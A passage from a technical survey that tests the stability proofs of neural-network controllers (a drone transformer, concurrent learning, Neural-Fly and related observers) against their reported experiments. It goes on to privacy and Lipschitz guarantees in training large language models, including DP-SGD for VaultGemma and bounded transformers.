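ϑ = V(0)/(α₁r²) + (α₂/α₁) · b₁/(b₂B²)

where α₁ and α₂ are constants for which V always lies between α₁‖z‖² and α₂‖z‖². The first term allows for the chance that z leaves the region, and the second for the chance that it exceeds B without leaving. The theorem says nothing unless ϑ is below 1, so B² must be larger than (α₂/α₁) · b₁/b₂.

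This sets a minimum size for B. The leak adds σθ̃ᵀθ to the rate of change of V, and because θ = θ* − θ̃, that is at most

−σ‖θ̃‖²/2 + σθ̄²/2

The first part is the only term in the proof that reduces the weight error, so b₂ must be less than σ/2. b₁ includes the second part. Dividing b₁ by b₂ cancels σ, and the ratio is always greater than θ̄². Since α₂ is at least as large as α₁, B exceeds θ̄ for every choice of gains.

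If all the network's weights stayed at zero, with no learning, the weight error would be at most θ̄, which is a tighter bound than the theorem gives. Projection alone also bounds the error, at 2θ̄, because both θ and θ* lie within the radius θ̄.

For the flight, θ̄ was 10 and Γ was 0.02, so V = ‖e‖²/2 + 25‖θ̃‖². The paper's formulas give α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 50, which makes B at least 100. Using the smallest valid α₂, which is 25, lowers this only to about 71. For a probability of 90 per cent, B has to be above 316 with the paper's constants. The same B is the theorem's only limit on the tracking error, and 100 is about 460 times the measured 0.2175 metres. (The comparison is rough because e contains speeds as well as positions.)

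The guaranteed speed of convergence is just as far from the measured speed. The drone settled in ten seconds, but the transient in the probability bound decays with a time constant of α₂/b₂. With σ set to one millionth, b₂ is below 0.0000005 and this time constant is more than three years.

The minimum for B grows with the network because θ̄ has to be large enough to contain the ideal weights. A radius of 10 allows 40,080 weights a root-mean-square size of 0.05. If that size stays the same, θ̄ grows as the square root of p, and the minimum rises from 100 to about 1,000 for four million weights and about 16,000 for a billion. However, engineers usually make individual weights smaller as layers get wider. With the usual scaling, the length of the weight vector grows only as the fourth root of p at a fixed depth, so a hundred times as many weights would roughly triple the minimum.

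### Whether the theorem covers the flight

The gain condition cannot have held during the flight. The region has to extend at least to B, so ρ must stay below 0.0000005 even where ‖z‖ is 100. By the definition of ρ, R could then never exceed about two millionths for any weights within the allowed radius. A transformer's output is far from being that close to linear in its weights. Changing the last layer and an earlier layer together adds the product of the two changes to R, and that product can easily be of order one.

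Raising k_e alone would not help, because the much smaller σ/2 determines b₀. Raising σ as well can satisfy the condition, but it suppresses the learning. If the remainder's coefficient, ρ/‖z‖, were 1, both σ and k_e would have to exceed 200. The leak would then erase the weights with a time constant of a quarter of a second. With the flight's settings, the leak reduced them by about 0.0005 per cent in four minutes.

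Two other assumptions fail. The theorem requires at least as many independent control inputs as states, but the drone had six states (three positions and three speeds) and only three inputs, all velocity commands. The bound on R also requires a smooth network, but this one uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. If such a unit has an input of 1, a current weight of −0.001 and an ideal weight of 0.01, its slope at the current weight is zero, so R includes the whole 0.01 difference between the current and ideal outputs. Scaling both weights toward zero shrinks R in proportion to the weight error, but the proof requires R to shrink as the square of that error.

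The flight is evidence that a network of this size can learn on a real aircraft without making it unstable. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, although Akbari and colleagues say that the bounded error in flight validates it. The error would have had to reach about 100 to contradict the theorem, and the theorem's conditions did not hold.

The transformer's contribution is less clear, because the researchers flew no other controller for comparison. The command already included the desired velocity and ordinary feedback with k_e = 0.8. Without any network, these two terms would hold the error at 0.22 metres if the drone's velocity differed from the command by a steady 0.17 metres per second.

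The last layer alone may also have done much of the learning. Layer normalization keeps the squared length of that layer's input, after the rectified units, at about 29. With a learning speed of 0.02, the layer's output therefore changes each second by about 0.6 times the tracking error, as long as its input changes slowly. Ordinary feedback that accumulates past error with a gain of 0.6 would do nearly the same, and with k_e = 0.8 that loop also settles in about ten seconds. Such a controller, with one adjustable number per axis, would have been an informative baseline.

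### Concurrent learning for all layers

Concurrent learning, which Patil analysed for linear models, reuses stored measurements to add information that leakage and projection cannot supply. In a deep network, the controller can't simply store the regressor, because Φ′ depends on the current weights. Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, therefore store inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ and recompute Φ′ at each update. For fitting a function to measured outputs, their first law is

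dθ/dt = proj(γ₁ Σ Φ′(xᵢ, θ)ᵀ(yᵢ − Φ(xᵢ, θ)) − γ₂θ)

where the sum runs over the stored points. This is gradient descent on the squared error over a stored data set, with weight decay and projection.

In place of persistent excitation, the proof requires finite excitation. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of Φ′ᵀΦ′ over the stored points. It must stay above some positive value from a certain time on, but the plant need not keep producing varied signals after that. The weight error then shrinks at a rate of at most

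γ₂/2 − γ₁ + γ₁μ

With γ₁ = 0.12 and γ₂ = 0.005, the values in the paper's control simulations, the rate is positive only if μ is above about 0.98. If μ = 2, the rate is 0.1225, and the leak's contribution to the final bound on the weight error can be as low as 0.14θ̄. The transformer's bound could never fall below θ̄, so informative data can fix that theorem's weakness.

Finite excitation is hard to satisfy for a large network, because each stored point supplies at most one independent equation per output. The transformer has six outputs, so it would need at least 6,680 points to determine its 40,080 weights. At 50 samples per second, collecting them would take more than two minutes of flight, even if no sample were redundant.

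Some weights may be impossible to determine from any data. Hart and colleagues give the example of the network w₁w₀x, whose output stays the same if one weight doubles and the other halves. They add a penalty on the size of the weights to select one solution, and derive a sufficient condition for it to be unique. The condition must hold for every allowed set of weights, including all zeros. But when the last layer's weights are zero, the earlier layers don't affect the output, so no data can determine their weights. A network with hidden layers therefore cannot satisfy the condition. The paper also gives a local version, which avoids this problem because it only has to hold at the ideal weights.

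The simulations covered two plants on two paths and used very small networks of four layers and two neurons. Compared with the 2022 law, which uses no stored data, concurrent learning reduced the error in fitting the unknown function by 40.5 to 73.6 per cent. At random points away from the path, it reduced this error by 58.9 to 74.8 per cent. The tracking error was about the same for all the laws.

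The simulations only partly match the theory. The controller stored just the last two seconds of data, a quarter of one lap of the circular path, and added an artificial disturbance to the weights to encourage exploration. On the circular path, both of the paper's laws met the excitation condition at least once, but the theorem requires it to hold from some time onward. On the other path, the second law never met the condition but still improved the fit.

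### Stored trajectories and noisy measurements

When applied to a machine, this method needs acceleration as its output yᵢ, which machines seldom measure directly. The 2025 controller estimates it with an observer and waits three seconds for the estimate to settle before storing data. Noise makes such estimates unreliable. For example, if velocity readings have random errors of 0.003, subtracting two readings taken a millisecond apart gives an acceleration error of about 4. Taking the readings 50 milliseconds apart reduces the error to about 0.08.

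*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) avoids estimating acceleration by storing 50-millisecond segments of trajectory. A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of a system's state, so integrating its output over time predicts the system's trajectory. For each segment, the method starts from the first measured state, predicts the rest with the current weights, and compares the prediction with the measurements.

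The difficulty for a Lyapunov proof is that the weights affect the prediction at every moment of the integration. Patil shows that the difference between the predicted and measured trajectories is nevertheless −(Wθ̃ + d), where W is a matrix and d contains the fitting error and the higher-order terms. The negative gradient of the squared difference is then

Hθ̃ + η

where H is never negative in any direction and η has a known bound. Apart from η, a step along this direction cannot increase the weight error.

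Short segments keep η small but also make H very small. If the only unknown is a constant factor θ in dv/dt = θu, and u is constant, the velocity error after t seconds is proportional to ut. For a segment of length T, H is then u²T³/3, which is about 0.00004u² when T = 0.05. The method therefore divides the gradient approximately by its curvature, a technique called Gauss–Newton.

Patil points out that the bound has the same weakness as the transformer's. Without excitation, the guaranteed limit on the weight error is more than 2θ̄, and more than 6θ̄ for one set of test gains, while projection alone gives about 2θ̄. In the main benchmark, where θ̄ is 60 and the allowed learning speeds range from 0.00001 to 1,000,000, the formula gives a limit of more than 26 million, compared with 123 from projection.

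The paper also proves a more useful result for windowed learning. Even without excitation, the result bounds the long-run average of θ̃ᵀΨθ̃, where Ψ is the sum of Φ′ᵀΦ′ over recent data. To first order, this quantity measures the network's error on the states the system visits, so it ignores weight errors that have no effect there. In a test with 25 weights and a known solution, the weight error fell to 27 per cent of its initial value in the directions the data determined well, but only to about 80 per cent overall.

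### Which experiments include SGD or Adam

| Work | Weights | Test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | about 2,000 | simulated control | other networks with Lyapunov-derived laws |
| Hart and colleagues | a few dozen at most | simulated control | the 2022 law |
| Akbari and colleagues | 40,080 | one drone flight | nothing |
| Patil | 25 to 356 | simulated model learning | other concurrent-learning laws and Adam |

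None of the three control experiments includes SGD or Adam, so they do not show whether a Lyapunov-derived law controls a machine better than an ordinary optimizer. Patil's experiments include Adam, but only for learning a model of a system that a separate controller already keeps stable.

The most closely matched comparison in these experiments gives both rules the same gradient, computed from a sliding window of recent data, and updates every 10 milliseconds. On the network with 25 weights, the normalized fitting error was 0.024 for Adam and 0.029 for the Lyapunov-based law. On a simulated robot arm with 86 weights, it was 0.12 for Adam and 0.089 for the Lyapunov-based law. With only three runs each and overlapping ranges, neither rule clearly fits better. The rules differed more in weight error on the 25-weight network, where it grew by 31 per cent with Adam and fell by 15 per cent with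 the Lyapunov-based law. However, Adam ran without leakage or projection, both of which an engineer could easily add.

The main benchmark compares Adam with the Gauss–Newton method on four simulated machines. Both methods use the same network, measurements, segment-selection rule and update interval. The table gives the error in predicting one second ahead, divided by the normal variation of the state. Each figure is the median of five runs.

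| Machine and weights | Adam, clean data | Gauss–Newton, clean data | Adam, noisy data | Gauss–Newton, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 73 | 0.183 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.038 |
| Cart with pole, 146 | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.741 | 0.302 |
| Two-link acrobot, 162 | 1.002 | 1.545 | 2.129 | 1.279 |
| Reaching arm, 162 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.088 | 0.075 |

The Gauss–Newton method has the lower median in six of the eight comparisons. Its advantage over the older concurrent-learning law is larger under noise, which raised that law's error more than threefold on the reaching arm and about eightfold on the pendulum and the cart. On the acrobot, none of the methods improved much on the untrained network's error of 1.52.

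The comparison with Adam is not quite even. Patil chose Adam's step size on a different machine, the robot arm, and it was the largest of the four tried, so a larger one might have worked better. The Gauss–Newton method also uses curvature, which Adam does not, so its lead may come from that rather than from the Lyapunov design. The proof also does not explain why the runs stayed stable. Patil tuned the gains for performance and reports that the method remains stable well below the thresholds in the theorems. In one check, the perturbation η for a related law was 0.42, while the proof's bound on it was 5.2.

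These networks are tiny by the standards of machine learning. On a simulated six-link swimmer, using a network with 356 weights, no method, including Adam, learned a useful model from 60 seconds of data. The Gauss–Newton method stores a square matrix with one row and one column for each weight. For 162 weights the matrix has about 26,000 entries, but for the transformer's 40,080 weights it would have 1.6 billion. The gradient law on the drone doesn't need this matrix because it uses the same learning rate for every weight.

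## Pretraining by gradient descent, adapting by a proved law, 2021 to 2026

The drone transformer adapted every layer in flight, and the resulting nonlinearity made the conditions of its theorem almost impossible to meet. Other designers avoid this problem by freezing most of the network. SGD or Adam trains it beforehand on recorded data, and a Lyapunov-derived law then adjusts only the last layer during operation. The output is linear in those last weights, so the frozen layers serve as a regressor, much as the fixed bumps of the early 1990s did. (A variant by Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, adapts the outermost layers continuously and updates the inner ones now and then in batches.)

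### Neural-Fly's features and coefficients

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) approximates the unknown force of the wind on a drone as φ(x)a, where φ is a set of features of the drone's state x that is the same in every wind, and the coefficients a depend on the wind.

A simple drag formula shows why this split can work. If a wind of speed w blows on a drone moving downwind at speed v, the force might be

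0.1(w − v)² = 0.1w² − 0.2wv + 0.1v²

The functions 1, v and v² are the same in every wind. Their coefficients are 3.6, −1.2 and 0.1 when w is 6, and 14.4, −2.4 and 0.1 when w is 12. A controller that has these functions needs to learn only three constants, while one without them has to track the force itself as it changes. If v = sin t and w = 12, the middle term swings by 2.4 in each direction, and an estimate that lags by 0.2 seconds is off by up to about a fifth of that amount.

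To collect training data, O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone along random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. For each of the resulting 36,000 measurements, they calculated the unexplained force from the drone's acceleration. Their network has 11 inputs (velocity, attitude and the four motor commands), about 6,900 weights and four outputs. Each of the three force components has its own coefficient for each output, so the controller adapts 12 numbers in flight.

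The training is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new conditions. Each step uses measurements from one wind and fits coefficients to 128 of them by least squares. SGD then improves the features so that the same coefficients also fit 256 other measurements from that wind.

The drone leans further in stronger wind, so the network could infer the wind from the drone's angle and learn features that store a separate response for each wind. Those features would fail if the drone leaned at a familiar angle in a different wind. The researchers therefore train a second network to identify the wind from the features, and penalize the first network when the second succeeds.

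They also prove that features and coefficients of this kind can approximate any analytic (very smooth) force as accurately as desired, given enough features. The theorem does not show that SGD will find good features or that four are enough.

### What the theorem covers

Let s be a filtered error that combines speed and position, as for the robot arm, but now measured as actual minus desired. For one axis, with the controller cancelling its estimate φâ of the wind force, the error follows

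m · ds/dt = −Ks − φã + d

where ã = â − a is the coefficient error and d is the representation error, the part of the force that the frozen features miss even with the best coefficients. The update law is

dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ(φâ − y)/R + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured wind force. The first term is leakage. The second corrects errors in predicting the force, as a Kalman filter does, and the third comes from the Lyapunov argument. The matrix P sets the learning speeds and changes in flight:

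dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφᵀφP/R

The designer chooses λ, Q and R. With V = ms² + ãᵀP⁻¹ã, the terms in sφã cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −2Ks² − ãᵀ(φᵀφ/R + P⁻¹QP⁻¹)ã + terms from d, noise, leakage and changes in the wind

The position error therefore converges exponentially to a region no larger than

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

where ε is the measurement noise and each quantity takes its largest value over time.

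Because P⁻¹QP⁻¹ is positive in every direction, the proof holds without persistent excitation. But the guaranteed convergence can be slow. If the features stay at zero, P settles at Q/(2λ) and the coefficient error shrinks at the rate λ. O'Connell and colleagues used a λ of 0.01, which gives a time constant of 100 seconds, but each of their wind-tunnel tests lasted about 44 seconds.

The proof requires the features to be bounded but does not depend on how they were trained, so a network with random weights would satisfy the theorem too. The paper also covers the case in which every feature is zero, where d is the entire wind force and only ordinary feedback resists it. Training affects the guarantee mainly by making d smaller, and no theorem limits d in a new wind. Adapting every layer would not remove the dependence on d, since Patil's bounds for a network that learns entirely online also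 grow with its fitting error.

Bounding d in advance is also hard because d depends on the drone's velocity and attitude. The theorem takes the largest d over the whole flight as given, so it can be criticized as circular for the same reason as the proofs for earlier neural controllers.

The theorem also assumes continuous time. When the researchers ran the law in simple discrete steps, P sometimes stopped being positive definite, so V could be negative and the Lyapunov argument no longer applied. They replaced these steps with the two-stage update of a digital Kalman filter, which keeps P positive definite.

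### Errors in the wind tunnel

The drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide, completing a lap every 6.28 seconds. The comparison included a conventional nonlinear controller that accumulates past error, and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control, which both estimate the missing force without a model of it. Two variants used Neural-Fly's update law, one with constants in place of the network and one with features trained on a different drone. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres over six laps, with wind speeds in metres per second.

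| Controller | Wind 0 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 + 2.4 sin t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's law, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

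The variant with constant features is the most informative baseline, because it differs from Neural-Fly only in the pretrained network. The network lowers the error by 42 per cent in still air and 35 per cent at 4.2 metres per second, both within the training range, and by 23 and 22 per cent at 8.5 and 12.1 metres per second, both beyond it. Neural-Fly's lead over INDI falls further, from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent in the strongest wind. O'Connell and colleagues also found a mismatch between predicted and measured forces, especially at higher wind speeds.

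The features became less useful outside the training range, but the drone using them still performed no worse than the alternatives. They reduced the error by 43 per cent in the varying wind, although the training data contained only steady winds. Using features from the other drone, which weighed about 1.5 kilograms instead of 2.5, added at most 1.1 centimetres to the error.

These results support extrapolation to about twice the training wind speed on one manoeuvre. The tests did not include a damaged propeller or an added load, and either could produce forces that no combination of the four features can fit.

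### Training features for tracking

Neural-Fly trains its features to predict force, but the controller has to follow a path. *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains features on the tracking error. The method fits a separate model to each recorded flight and simulates the adaptive controller with every model along many paths. Gradient descent through the whole simulation then reduces the average tracking error, with a small penalty on control effort. The same procedure trains the feedback gains and learning speeds, which engineers otherwise tune on the real machine.

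They tested the method on a simulated aircraft moving in a vertical plane, with winds of up to 6 metres per second in training and up to 10 in the tests. When training data were scarce, their features tracked better than features trained to predict the motion, whatever the controller's gains. With up to 50 training flights, the prediction-trained features caught up at some gains. That baseline came from an earlier method by O'Connell's group and lacked Neural-Fly's force-prediction term, so the experiment does not show which approach would perform better on a real drone.

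The guarantee is also weaker than Neural-Fly's. The last layer A follows dA/dt = Γsφᵀ, and tracking is guaranteed to converge only if some constant A reproduces the unknown force exactly. The law has neither leakage nor projection, so the weights can drift when the fit is inexact. Ten-second test flights would be unlikely to reveal this drift.

### Adapting one inner layer after a fault

Correcting an earlier layer of a network can work better than correcting the last one. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) adapt one layer of a network that helps a spacecraft turn when some of its reaction wheels have weakened. The spacecraft turns by speeding up or slowing down these wheels. They train the network on simulated faults, then choose the layer before deployment by adding random noise to each layer's weights in turn and simulating faults that were not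 in the training data. They pick the layer for which the noise changes the average tracking error most favourably.

This is a questionable way to find the most useful layer. The effects of small random changes in opposite directions largely cancel, so the score mostly measures the curvature of the error. If the error were 3w for some positive weight w, small noise would leave the average error unchanged and the score would be zero, even though lowering w would reduce the error.

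The method selected the fourth of six layers, with 225 of the network's roughly 940 weights. The update law is

dW/dt = Γδzᵀ − γW

where z is the input to the layer and δ is the tracking error after backpropagation to that layer. The theorem concludes that the tracking and weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded. It assumes that some constant set of weights in this one layer would nearly cancel the fault while the other layers stay frozen.

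Adapting an inner layer brings back the nonlinearity that last-layer adaptation avoids. The proof assumes a fixed bound on the remainder of a first-order expansion, but this remainder can grow with the tracking and weight errors that the theorem is supposed to bound. The leakage is another weakness because it gradually erases the layer's training. Pulling the weights toward their trained values W₀ instead would make the leakage part of the bound depend on the distance from W₀ to the ideal weights, which could be much smaller than the size of the ideal weights.

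In the simulation, one wheel lost 50 per cent of its strength and another lost 75 per cent. Updating the fourth layer gave a smaller error than updating the first, the fifth or none. The published comparison omits the last layer, which is the one usually updated, so it does not show that selecting an inner layer was worthwhile.

A second theorem adds a detector that estimates the remaining strength of each wheel. Under further assumptions, sufficiently accurate estimates give a smaller bound on the tracking error. For the second wheel, the simulated detector estimated 55 per cent when the true value was 25 per cent. The estimation error divided by the estimate is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.75. Taheri and colleagues report that tracking nevertheless became worse, which is consistent with the theorem because a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller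 error.

### Feedback for what the features miss

Frozen features cannot represent every new condition, but ordinary feedback can cancel part of what they miss. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, combine pretrained features and adaptive coefficients with an observer, which estimates the total disturbance from the measured motion. If the coefficients are already the best available, the error d̃ in the estimated disturbance follows

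dd̃/dt = −Ld̃ − dγ/dt

where γ is the part that the features miss and L is the observer's gain. The final error then depends on how fast γ changes, and its size no longer matters.

With L = 10, the observer eventually leaves no error when γ is a constant 2, an error of about 0.2 when γ is 2 sin t, and an error of about 1.8 when γ is 2 sin 20t. Raising L would help with fast changes, but it also amplifies noise in the measured state. Yang and colleagues state a bound for when the coefficients also adapt, but they omit the proof for the complete control loop, saying it is similar.

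*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) adapts no weights in flight. It uses Adam to train a network to predict the disturbances that a conventional observer estimated on earlier flights. During operation, the frozen network supplies a first estimate and the observer corrects the remaining error.

Their boundedness proof relies on limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. They enforce this limit during training by capping how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Without the limit, a small movement of the drone could cause a large jump in the network's estimate, and the observer's correction might come too late.

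The proof bounds the rate of change of the remaining disturbance by

L₁ + L_N(C + terms that grow with the tracking and observer errors)

where L₁ limits how fast the true disturbance changes, L_N is the network's Lipschitz constant, and C covers the planned motion and changes in the control input. Without a network, the bound would be L₁ alone. The network therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee, and any benefit has to come from accurate predictions in practice. The proof also assumes that the control input changes at a limited rate. Zhang and colleagues enforce this by restricting each step of the command, but while that restriction is active, the drone is no longer following the control law in the proof.

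For new conditions, they record the sum of the network's prediction and the observer's correction, and use it to retrain the network offline. The conventional observer keeps working while they collect this data, so the drone does not depend on the old network being accurate. They tested the controller on a drone landing near the ground, including landings beside a slope that was not in the training data.

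### How much assurance remains

For drones in wind, freezing most of the network reduces capability only slightly. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind tested, and its controller needs only about 10 milliseconds per update on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. However, new conditions have to resemble some combination of the learned features, unless engineers retrain the network or feedback can make up the difference.

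The guarantee on adaptation is stronger than the transformer's because the proof for the last layer has no remainder from nonlinear weights. As long as the features and the representation error stay bounded, the 12 coefficients do too. An engineer can also replace the network without a new proof if the new network meets the same conditions.

But engineers still have to test how accurate the features are in the conditions where the drone will fly. The proof can turn a known representation error into a bound on the tracking error, but it doesn't establish how large the representation error is. A Lipschitz limit helps between tested states only if they are close together, and that takes far more data than anyone can collect in flight. With 11 inputs, even ten values of each would give 100 billion combinations, compared with Neural-Fly's 36,000 measurements.

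## Guarantees in the training of large models, 2016 to 2026

Neural-Fly's stability proof covers only the few coefficients that change in flight, not the accuracy of its pretrained weights. A large language model has billions of pretrained weights and usually no adaptive layer, so any proof about it has to concern the training procedure or the finished network. Over the past decade, researchers have changed how neural networks are trained to secure properties of both the procedure and the finished network, and have measured how much these changes reduce accuracy.

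### Private training

Language models can memorize passages of their training text and repeat them word for word, including people's personal details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much any single training example can influence the result. Martín Abadi and colleagues applied it to deep learning in 2016 with a method called DP-SGD.

Each step starts with a random batch, in which every example has the same small chance of being included. The computer calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise to the sum:

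θ ← θ − (γ/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

B is the expected batch size, and the noise in each weight has standard deviation sC, where s is the noise multiplier. Because of the clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C, whatever the example contains. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch.

The guarantee compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models,

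P(model in S, with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two runs exchanged. In plain words, no outcome becomes more than e^ε times as likely because of one example, apart from a small allowance δ.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights trained in this way, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in nine billion. If the model would have produced a phone number by chance with a probability of one in a million, including a passage with that number in the training data can raise the probability to at most 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. An attacker who at first thinks the passage is as likely to be in the data as not can become at most 88 per cent sure either way, leaving δ aside. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have.

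The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Under the general rule for groups, the factor for two sequences is e⁴, or about 55. For seven it is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so a passage that occurs seven times has almost no formal protection.

Tests suggest that the actual protection is better than the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared the next 50 it generated with the original. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even when they allowed a tenth of the text to differ. The true rate for such passages is therefore probably below three in a million.

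### What privacy costs

Noise is tolerable only if the batch is very large. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and its noise multiplier was 0.614. The noise in the average gradient is then about a millionth of C for each weight, where C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient. Over a billion weights, the noise vector has length 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, its length would be 19C. To make such large batches practical, Sinha and colleagues shortened the sequences. They trained on about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, using 2,048 chips.

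They compared the result with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for four of their seven tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
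| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma scored higher than GPT-2 on three of the six tests with a GPT-2 score, and lower on the other three. Privacy probably explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

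The largest relative loss was on factual questions, as one would expect, because the method prevents a fact that occurs in only one or two sequences from influencing the weights much. Clipping treats a historical date the same way as a home address. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about a related drawback, the tendency of language models to state false information fluently.

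Developers can reduce computation by pretraining a model normally and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the shorter training on specialized data that follows. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal details during pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

### Why the privacy proof scales

The privacy proof depends on the random choice of batches, the clipping limit and the noise, all of which the developer controls. It doesn't assume that ideal weights exist, that the loss is smooth or that the network can fit the data. It would hold even if an adversary had written the training text. The Lyapunov proofs for deep networks have to bound the effect of nonlinear weights and a fitting error that nobody can measure directly.

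The privacy proof does not depend on the number of weights, but the length of the noise vector grows as the square root of that number. With the same batch size, a model a hundred times as large would receive a noise vector ten times as long, or about 0.4C. A larger batch can compensate for this but requires more computation.

The developer still has to make the software match the guarantee's assumptions. The privacy calculation for VaultGemma assumes that every batch is a fresh random draw, so Sinha and colleagues had to build this sampling into the system that feeds data to the model. A programming error there could invalidate the stated ε without visibly affecting training.

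The proof of DP-SGD's privacy guarantee needs no model of the world because the guarantee concerns only how the training data influence the weights. A model trained with DP-SGD on text full of false medical advice could give false medical advice and still meet the privacy guarantee.

### Transformers with a limited sensitivity

A Lipschitz bound, which Neural-ESO used for its small disturbance network, guarantees a limit on how sensitive a trained network is to changes in its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) enforced such bounds throughout the training of transformers with up to 145 million weights.

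They first had to change the architecture. Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, so they reduced its internal scores and kept its inputs within a known size. They also removed layer normalization, which divides a signal by its own size and can therefore react sharply when the signal is small. The shortcuts around each block were another problem. If a block returns its input unchanged, adding input and output doubles every distance, and twelve such blocks multiply it by 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average,

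(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. This average cannot increase distances unless the block does.

The remaining task was to limit the weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in its main directions, and the largest of them is its Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues mostly trained with Muon, whose updates have a known maximum size, and applied a correction after each step. One of their corrections, the spectral soft cap, passes every singular value x through two formulas in turn:

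x → x − αx³, then x → x + αx³

Suppose the limit is 1 and α is 0.1. If a training step raises a singular value from 1 to 1.02, the correction lowers it to 0.99, while a singular value of 0.2 changes by less than 0.01%. Ordinary weight decay would shrink both by the same fraction. Newhouse and colleagues prove that for every step size there is an α that keeps the matrix's singular values within the limit. The proof does not extend to AdamW, because the largest singular value of its updates has no fixed limit.

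The table gives their results for the 145-million-weight model on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens in new text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tight limit | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
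| Loose limit | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The tight limit reduced accuracy by almost half. The loose limit matched the ordinary model after four times as much training, but its bound has no practical meaning because it would allow an input change of one part in a billion to alter the output by a factor of 10²⁵⁵.

The bound is so large because it combines the worst case of every layer. A feedforward block with two matrices at the limit of 16 can multiply distances by up to 227. The bound for attention also grows with the size of its inputs, which earlier layers may have increased. No real input is likely to produce the worst case in every layer at once. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal signal in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The measured behaviour was far better than the guarantee, as it was with the drone transformer's tracking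 bound.

The modified architecture diverged without the limits but trained stably with them, even though it lacked the normalization layers that engineers usually add for stability.

Even a bound of 10 gives little assurance about text. A word can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another word, and in this model the vectors for two words can differ by as much as 2, so replacing one word may change the output scores by up to 20. A shift of 20 in the difference between the scores of two possible next words multiplies the odds of one against the other by almost 500 million.

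At a small scale, a tight bound may not worsen performance. A transformer with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 reached a lower loss on Shakespeare's text than a well-known larger baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8, that were both right about 45 per cent of the time. When they altered the images to mislead the classifiers, the one with the smaller bound stayed accurate for longer as the changes grew larger.

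### Certified robustness for images

Images can change by very small amounts, and an attacker can often find a change too small to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A Lipschitz bound can rule this out for a particular image. If the score of the chosen label exceeds the next-highest score by m, no change smaller than

m / (√2 · K)
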